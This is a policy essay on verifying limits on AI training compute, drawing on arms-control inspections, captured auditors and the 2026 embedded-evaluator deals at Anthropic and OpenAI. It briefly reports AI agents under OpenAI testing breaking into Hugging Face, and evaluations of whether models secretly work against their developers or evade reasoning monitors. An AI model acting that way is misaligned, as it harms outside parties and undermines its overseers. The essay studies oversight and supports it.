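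The gate was the right place for inspectors because a missile has to leave the factory before it can be used. But the plant still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. It shipped the SS-25 in sealed canisters, so an SS-20 could have left in an SS-25 canister. The inspectors therefore had the right to weigh, measure and X-ray railcars large enough to hold a missile, and to have eight canisters a year opened for inspection.

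The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. It was not ready when the first year ended, and in early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and the storage of its tapes. On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile came out, and they refused to let the Americans scan it. By agreement, the railcar waited in a building in the American compound, under constant observation. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the Soviets took it away unscanned on March 9 and sent out two more. The inspectors protested, took photographs and had one canister opened. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) described this as probably the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty. The Soviets accepted the scanner after experts from both countries spent five days at the site, and it was working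 by the end of the month.

The United States learned of the obstruction at once because its inspectors were standing at the gate. But they could not tell what was in the railcars by measuring them, so they still needed either the scanner or an open canister. An auditor in a data center would have the same problem. He could see that a rack was busy, but he would need instruments, records or a re-run of the work to tell whether it was running a model for customers or training a banned one.

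AI Frontiers cites the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases as evidence that whole-lab inspection could work, but those inspectors did not read the other side's internal messages. At Votkinsk, they lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day in advance to leave, and went out only with an escort. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the United States do go inside, but they are not foreigners. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival state's inspectors the access of a domestic regulator, and neither precedent shows that states would accept that.

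The nearest equivalent of Votkinsk would be auditors who watch the loading dock for chips and the network cables for data. For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, favor keeping inspectors even farther away. They would rely first on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors on routine visits to the largest sites or when something looks wrong. They point out that arms inspectors have often had to determine only whether a substance was present, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. That difficulty is a good reason to keep the rules simple. I expect that an auditor checking a cap on training could get most of the information he needs from the loading dock, the racks and the scheduler.

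### What stays out of sight

An auditor sees only the sites that the inspected party has declared. The IAEA's early inspections focused on declared nuclear facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991. The agency has since taken into account everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. Scher calls secret data centers the hardest challenge for verification, and AI Frontiers relies on chip tracking, satellite images and electricity data to find them.

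The auditor's count still helps with that search. Harack and colleagues observe that the supply of computing power is finite, so the more of it a verifier accounts for, the less can remain hidden. Suppose chipmakers' records show that a country's companies have bought 1 million H100s, and auditors have found 970,000 of them. At most 30,000 can be in a secret building, unless the country has smuggled in others or makes its own. That is a tight limit compared with most inventories, but the warehouse needs only 20,000 chips, so the auditors would have to account for more than 98 percent of the total to rule it out.

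An auditor can also be misled by a record that was false before they opened it. Read-only access stops inspectors from altering a company's files, but the company can still alter them. Whole-lab inspection is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on monitoring systems that the companies operate. One remedy is for the company to give the auditor a hash of each day's logs at midnight, so that any later change can be detected. Scher mentions a similar signed ledger for software code. Neither method helps if the scheduler recorded a secret job as idle time from the start.

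To find work that the log omits, an auditor has to compare the log with the machines. He could inspect a random sample of the servers that the log lists as idle. If one in ten of them is secretly running a job, checking 29 gives him a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But an operator who sees him coming can stop the job before he reaches the rack, so he would do better to leave a current probe on the power cable and read it later.

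## Can auditors inside a company stay independent of it?

If a current probe shows that servers listed as idle were busy all night, that helps the verifier only if the auditor reports it, and he may have reasons not to. The company may have hired him and may decide whether to renew his contract. Even if someone else pays him, the company may pick him from a list of candidates, choose which employees brief him, or have the power to send him home. His contract may also let the company delete parts of his report.

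An auditor who spends every day with the staff may also come to see things their way, even if nobody pressures the auditor to. Economists call this regulatory capture. It is a familiar problem in bank supervision, because American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed and why. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture of deference to the banks. One supervisor told Beim of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

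### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories needed a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

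The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with three main changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements shortly after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

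Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians' measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Out of every 100 factories, then, the auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were breaking the limit. A clean report was therefore almost worthless, because at best it lowered the chance that a factory was in violation from 59 to 56 percent.

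Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the factories' emissions vary), mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

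The researchers made their changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may be the hardest to copy in a data center. A chimney's emissions will probably be similar a few days later, but a second auditor cannot go back and see what a rack was doing last month. He can still recount the chips and re-run part of a job from saved files. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory that failed its audit, whereas a government that had ordered the violation itself would not want to punish it.

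Paying auditors centrally would be cheap. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips needs four resident auditors at $500,000 each per year. An annual levy of $20 per chip would cover them, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already raises most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

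### The hole at Davis-Besse

Inspectors whom the government appoints and pays can still fail. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurized water. The corrosion had gone on for years while the NRC's resident inspectors worked at the plant.

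The NRC's task force on the failure concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had not followed up on earlier leaks at other plants, and that the agency had not put together the information it already had. Congress's auditors reported in 2004 that inspectors knew of leaks and corrosion at the plant but did not recognize their significance. Because the NRC considered the operator a good performer, it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

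A third inquiry, by the agency's inspector general, examined a decision at headquarters to delay a shutdown. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the company objected and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The inspector general found that the wish to limit the company's costs had considerably influenced the decision. The operator's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million.

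None of this involved a bribe, and better pay rules would not have prevented it. The people on site saw the signs without understanding them, and their superiors trusted the company too much. Under a compute agreement, an auditor could send his raw observations every week to analysts who have never met the staff and who can compare the site with others. He should report unexplained chip-hours even when he believes what the cluster manager told him about them.

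Rotation would also help. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. A compute verifier might want shorter terms, but a newcomer would not know, for example, that the cluster used to average 41 percent utilization. If two auditors each serve two years and the verifier replaces one every year, the site always has someone with at least a year's experience.

### Evaluators move into AI companies

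In 2026, leading AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators for longer stays. These evaluators assess models rather than compliance with a compute limit, but they request the same kinds of access an embedded auditor would need. The companies' responses show which kinds are hard to get.

Until July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had worked mostly from outside AI companies. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did so under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026),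 they spent only six days on site and had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture's staff would get access "comparable to an employee's". On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16.

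| Evaluator | Company | What it assesses | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of the company's own risk staff |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; the two were still working out details in September |
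| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behavior tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
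| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so some of these terms probably took hard bargaining.

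An auditor's right to publish its conclusions is less useful if it can't also publish the evidence. When METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers. That may be a fair reason, but readers then have to take METR's word for the result, which they can do only if they think METR is independent.

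### Apollo's terms

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, whose main terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, is unusually detailed. Apollo will publish two reports. The first will cover whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and the second whether models have tried to do so and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case.

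The rules on staff conversations are stricter. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against employees who are mistaken or resentful. But where there are no records to check an employee's statement against, the company decides whether it can be published. A compute agreement could keep the rule but add that if the company refuses to confirm or deny a specific statement, the verifier is automatically entitled to inspect the machines in question.

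OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

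OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Four months of access to source code, training data and unreleased models is far more than outsiders had in June. But an approved list would be nearly useless for finding a deliberate violation. The company would leave the purchasing manager and the technician who wired the warehouse off the list, and neither could approach the auditor without the company finding out.

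### Conflicts of interest

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter on how such evaluators should work. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, asks that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. It also rules out any payment that depends on the findings.

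Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture on the same day, and that choice seems to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a commercial partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train on its Claude models and the two companies would develop products together for regulated industries. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources", the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

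METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about most of the forum's twelve members. He describes them as tied to the industry through donors and people who move between the two. His sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the forum's written standard for independence. He finds that its check on employment misses pending job offers and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also does not address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a critical report.

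Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators have motives to be lenient, but not that any of them softened a finding. METR's willingness to state how much Anthropic had redacted is slight evidence against leniency. But the auditors in Gujarat had a similar motive, keeping their contract for the next year, and it made their reports unreliable.

A compute verifier would find it easier to avoid such ties than an auditor of model behavior would. Few people can judge whether an advanced model is deceiving its developers, and most of them have worked at an AI company, hope to, or have friends who do. A compute verifier needs accountants, network engineers and data center technicians to count chips and reconcile a scheduler's log, and it can hire them from other industries. It could also bar them from working for the inspected company for, say, two years after they leave the verifier.

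### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The two sides disagree about the reason.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their chats with the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

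The researchers deny that they did anything wrong. Korbak wrote that he was told only verbally, and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining employees would be afraid to work closely with outsiders.

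OpenAI's research leaders answered on October 9 in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

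Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. A company must be able to punish an employee who leaks its designs. Disappearing messages look like an attempt to hide something, but they are also a common precaution among people who discuss sensitive matters. Either way, employees who deal with auditors in future will remember that the main contact for the last investigation lost his job.

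The terms for METR at Anthropic suggest part of a remedy. The company told its employees to share information with METR except in a few named categories, such as model architecture. Under such a rule, an employee knows in advance what he can safely say, whereas under an approved list he needs permission to talk at all. A compute treaty could list the exceptions and require a company to tell the verifier, confidentially, in writing and in advance, why it wants to dismiss anyone who regularly works with the auditor. The company could still invent a reason, but it would have to give that reason to an outsider who knows the employee.

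### What an auditor of compute would need

Anthropic had METR's team in place 33 days after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI signed its agreements after 65 days. Companies can evidently arrange access quickly when their leaders want to, though these two were also under pressure. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 29 that includes outside evaluation, and California sued OpenAI over safety failures in the week of its announcement, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. But the companies chose the evaluators, set the scope and could decline to renew, and a compute agreement would have to take those powers away from them.

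An auditor would also need information that companies guard closely. Anthropic names "compute or training information" as an example of what it cannot share publicly. Model architecture is off limits even to METR, and this may include the number of weights. An auditor needs that number to estimate how many operations a training run took. Counting chip-hours avoids the problem because it requires no knowledge of the model.

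In one respect, staying independent is easier for a compute auditor than for someone who evaluates AI models. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubted that tests of a model reveal much about how it will behave elsewhere. When results are this uncertain, an evaluator who has grown fond of the company can always interpret them in its favor. An auditor who finds 19,000 chips where the register lists 20,000 has less room to do that.

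### Auditors from a rival state

If Chinese auditors worked in an American data center, the company would neither pay them nor offer them jobs, and they would have every reason to look for violations. The main danger would be spying. The auditors might copy designs, map the building's defenses or identify engineers worth recruiting. (Capture would still be possible in a cruder form, since a government can try to bribe or blackmail a foreigner who lives on its territory for years.)

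A suspicion of spying can do great damage to an inspection body, as it did to the UN's first commission for disarming Iraq. Governments lent the commission many of its inspectors and paid their salaries. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Its inspectors had left Iraq the month before and never returned. The Security Council replaced the commission with the body that Hans Blix later led, whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN paid them from Iraq's oil revenue, which it controlled, so Iraq paid for its own inspections without choosing the inspectors, much as the factories in Gujarat did under the new system.

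States usually also want a right to reject individual inspectors. This helps keep out spies, but a state can use it to get rid of the best experts. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors. The agency's head said they made up about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors there. A compute agreement could limit each side to a few rejections a year and let the verifier replace anyone rejected with someone of equal skill.

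An auditor who depends on the company tends to overlook violations, while one from a rival state may exaggerate them. A clean report is therefore more convincing from the rival's auditor, and an accusation from an auditor with friendly ties. A mixed team could use both tendencies. If a rival's auditor and one from a third country inspect each rack together and both sign the count, the company would have to win over two people with different employers, and the third-country auditor could see whether the rival's was photographing anything other than serial numbers.

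## How does a tip become a finding that states can act on?

A tip is usually a lead that the verifier can use to decide where to look for evidence that does not depend on the person who gave the tip. Anyone who doubts a count of chips can count them again, but a tip is often just one person's word. A technician who wired a warehouse for AI chips may not know whether his government declared it, and he may misremember the month or the number of chips. Other states will hear his claim secondhand, together with his government's denial.

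### From a tip to a decision

The verifier first has to judge whether the source could know what he claims, and why he is reporting it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) presents a fictional case that experts from eight countries discussed at a workshop. A chemical worker tells an American pediatrician that his plant is making "gas warfare agents", and when she gets home she calls the State Department. She has no obvious reason to lie, but she knows only what the worker told her and never learned his name, so the verifier would want to find him.

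A source with direct access, such as the technician, can answer more. The verifier could ask who hired him and where the cables ran, and include a few questions whose answers it already knows. If he has a grudge against his employer or hopes for asylum, the verifier would have reason to look harder for confirmation, though his report could still be true.

The next step is to find a second source whose information doesn't come from the first, since a colleague who had only heard the worker's story would add almost nothing. In the workshop's case, the second source is an intercepted phone call in which two plant managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a Ministry of Defense order. One of the chemicals is an ingredient of nerve agents.

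The verifier then compares the report with records. At the fictional plant, infrared images show unusual activity at night. For a hidden data center, Wasil and colleagues suggest satellite images of heat and cooling equipment, electricity data, customs records and large payments for AI hardware. The warehouse's 20,000 H100s would draw up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is enough for more than 10,000 American homes. A cheater can put the data center inside a power plant, pump its heat into a lake, or buy equipment through shell companies. But a trick that hides the data center from one kind of record may not hide it from another. For example, chips made at home don't appear in customs records, but they use as much electricity as imported ones. A tip also makes the search much easier, because analysts know which building and which months to examine.

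Asking the inspected party for an explanation may settle the matter, since the building could be a legitimate data center that someone forgot to declare. But asking also warns a cheater, so the verifier should first arrange satellite coverage of the site. A line of trucks leaving the next night would then be evidence. If the answer does not resolve the doubt, inspectors visit at short notice and report what they find. The states then decide whether those facts amount to a violation and how to respond.

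### How much a tip should change the verifier's mind

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a country is breaking the agreement. If it is, there is a 30 percent chance that someone reports it. If it is complying, there is still a 2 percent chance that somebody reports a violation, by mistake or out of malice. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a violation after a tip is

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 44 percent.

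Suppose there are 1,000 such countries, and 50 of them are cheating. A tip comes from 15 of the 50 cheating countries and from 19 of the 950 complying ones, so 15 of the 34 countries with a tip are cheating.

The other 966 countries produce no tip, and 35 of them are cheating, so the absence of a tip lowers the chance of a violation only from 5 to 3.6 percent. A tip multiplies the odds of a violation by 15 (30 percent divided by 2 percent), and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.7 (70 percent divided by 98 percent).

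A single tip of this quality is more than enough to justify an inspection, but a state that announced a violation based on it alone would be wrong more often than right. Years without a report are also weak evidence that a government is complying, because most cheaters would have the same record. The table shows how these results change with different invented rates.

| Chance of a tip if there is a violation | Chance of a tip if there is none | Chance of a violation after a tip | Chance of a violation after silence |
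|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 89% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.5% |

Screening out false reports makes accusations much more credible, but it doesn't make a lack of reports any more reassuring. A lack of reports is reassuring only if nearly every violation would produce one, which requires reporting channels that reach more people and protection that they trust.

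A second piece of evidence can settle many cases. Suppose analysts would find unexplained power use at 60 percent of the sites where a tip is true and at 5 percent of those where it is false. If they find it, the chance of a violation rises from 44 to 90 percent. If they do not, it falls to 25 percent. This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Analysts who class ordinary power use as suspicious only because they have read the tip would be counting the tip twice.

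### Three human sources

In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq had admitted in July to producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel fled, and before inspectors had questioned him, Iraq conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. It also admitted to a crash program in 1990 to build a nuclear weapon. The government blamed Kamel for the concealment and led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents. The defection worked mainly by frightening Iraq into disclosing what it expected Kamel to reveal.

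When the inspectors interviewed Kamel in Jordan on August 22, he also said that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. They lacked the records to confirm this. Gunmen killed Kamel within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996. American officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, without mentioning his statement about their destruction. The investigations after the 2003 invasion found that he had been essentially right.

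In the second case, an Iranian opposition group in exile announced at a press conference in Washington in August 2002 that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group had the location of Natanz right but described it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. That December, American analysts studying commercial satellite images concluded that the plant was probably for enriching uranium, a process that can also produce material for bombs. The IAEA had asked to visit in September, but Iran did not let inspectors in until February 2003. They found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls meant for about 50,000.

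Even this did not prove a violation. Under the rules then in force, Iran had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The inspectors suspected that Iran could not have come so far without testing centrifuges with uranium, which it would have had to report. Iran denied any such tests and did not allow sampling at a workshop in Tehran until August 2003, after it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted to tests there. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, three years after the press conference, whereas the training run in the warehouse would take five months.

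(One correct report did not make the opposition group reliable. In 2015 it announced another secret enrichment site and showed a photograph of a heavy door there, which analysts traced to the website of a company that sells safes.)

The third source was an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called "Curveball". He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories where Iraq made biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the United States but would not let American officers question him. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the trucks to the UN Security Council, citing Curveball as an eyewitness along with three other sources. One of the three was a defector whom American military intelligence had already labeled a fabricator, but analysts preparing the speech missed the warning.

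Good physical evidence had contradicted Curveball's story for years. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out of a building, but analysts assumed it was temporary or a deception. UN inspectors visited the site three days after Powell's speech. They found the wall, and their samples showed no trace of biological weapons. The invasion went ahead the following month. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted publicly that he had made the story up.

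There was reason to doubt him, because he had a motive to please his hosts and the agency that relied on him most could not question him. But the analysts made a worse mistake in how they treated the wall. If they counted a missing wall as confirmation and an actual wall as deception, no image could have changed their minds. A verifier can guard against this by writing down, before looking at the records, what it expects to see if the tip is true and what would count against it.

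### Inspections at short notice

An inspection is the most direct way to test a tip, and the best-developed legal model is the challenge inspection, made at short notice at a site under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state request one anywhere on another member's territory. A state can first ask for an explanation, which the other has to give within ten days, but it does not have to. Once it requests an inspection, events move quickly:

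1. The other members of the 41-seat Executive Council have 12 hours to stop the inspection if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. That takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
2. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.
3. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site, according to the inspection annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention.
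4. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours. The state has to provide access but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and it can propose other ways to show that it is complying.
5. The council reviews the team's report. It decides whether there was a violation, and also whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

Under a compute agreement, a cheater with two days' notice probably couldn't hide its chips, but it might be able to hide what they had been doing. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the warehouse would hold some 325 tonnes of servers. Moving them in two days would be difficult, and satellite images might show the trucks. But a technician could wipe the disks within minutes. The inspectors would then find a large undeclared cluster, which would itself breach the duty to declare, but they wouldn't learn what had been trained on it.

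Tucker thought chemical inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and would more probably find a pattern of discrepancies. The workshop also heard that British practice inspections had taught inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anomalies and ask the inspected state to explain them. The British had concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access.

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, still trains inspectors for one, but as of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the airports or other entry points that a team would use.

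By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention but had not asked for an inspection. Tucker says states hold back because of politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. An inspection that found nothing could also damage the accuser's credibility. States have also had less confrontational options, such as the other kinds of mission that the OPCW has sent to Syria, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere after toxic chemicals were used as weapons.

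Syria was perhaps the strongest case for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing three sites after a chemical attack in Douma. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great-power patron. Russia, Syria's patron, could not have blocked the inspection on its own, because that takes 31 votes. But it could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council, so an accuser had less to gain from proving a violation.

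The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues adapts these rules for AI. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

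Inspections would be faster under the draft than under the chemical convention, but much easier to block. An inspection requires consensus on the council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and the article does not exclude the accused from the decision. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Both the accuser and the accused also have to approve the inspectors. The chemical convention's voting rule would not work on a council of two, because it excludes both the accuser and the accused, leaving nobody to vote. It might be better for an inspection to go ahead whenever either country asks for one, with the limit of 20 a year to prevent harassment.

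Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This should work well at monitored data centers. A secret warehouse sends the verifier no computing data, so the trigger there might be a gap in the chip register or an unexplained load on the power grid. The agreement could also make an inspection automatic when a credible tip matches one independent record. In the example above, such a match put the chance of a violation at 90 percent.

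### When the evidence stays ambiguous

An inspection may not settle the question. If inspectors would find a real violation four times out of five, finding nothing lowers the probability of a violation from 44 percent to about 14 percent, which is still nearly three times as high as before the tip.

Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to such findings. The mildest is to ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides who are used to clearing up misunderstandings. The verifier can also investigate the suspicious company or site more intensively. It might interview more staff, test more chips, or re-run more work than would be practical at every site. The inspected party also spends time and money on this, which gives honest companies a reason to keep their records in order.

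If doubts remain, the verifier can ask for more intrusive checks. A test that normally gives only a yes-or-no result could give more detail, and more people could read the company's declarations, beginning with its own employees. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read the code, which would expose the company's secrets to them.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the inspected party switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a week's pause at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $34 million. The pause would stop a violation at that site but would not affect the undeclared chips in the warehouse.

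The last option is to apply part of a penalty, or to apply it with some probability. This is meant for a state that commits many small violations, each hard to confirm. If there were ten unrelated incidents, each with a 44 percent chance of being a violation, the chance that all ten were innocent would be 0.3 percent. A verifier that required near certainty about each incident would never act. But partial penalties also punish some states that have done nothing wrong, and accused states will raise that objection. I expect states would accept these penalties more readily if they took the form of extra monitoring, and would reserve sanctions for cases with physical evidence. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the consequences of a violation range from extra monitoring to sabotage and military strikes, so a mistake like the one about Curveball could do serious harm.

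### Planted reports, exposed sources and secret evidence

A rival might plant a false report to get its inspectors into a sensitive building, or to impose the expense of an inspection. If planted reports raised the chance of a tip about a compliant country from 2 to 10 percent, a tip would mean only a 14 percent chance of a violation. A cheating government could even plant a false report about itself. Inspectors would find no violation at the building named, and the government could cite that failed inspection when a genuine report arrived.

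The verifier can defend itself by asking for a detail that is hard to invent and easy to check. The technician might, for example, supply serial numbers from a few servers in the warehouse. If the register lists the chips in those servers as destroyed, his story becomes much more credible. A forger might copy real numbers from elsewhere, but would need access to the company's equipment or records. The Chemical Weapons Convention also discourages false accusations by states, because the council can consider making a state pay for an inspection it requested abusively, but that would not deter an anonymous individual.

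An inspection can expose an honest source, just as a careless follow-up question can. A state requesting a challenge inspection has to provide the information behind its concern, so it should first use the tip to find other evidence, such as the building's power use, and base the request on that evidence alone. Inspectors should also tour the whole site, because going directly to the suspected room would suggest to their hosts that someone had told them where to look.

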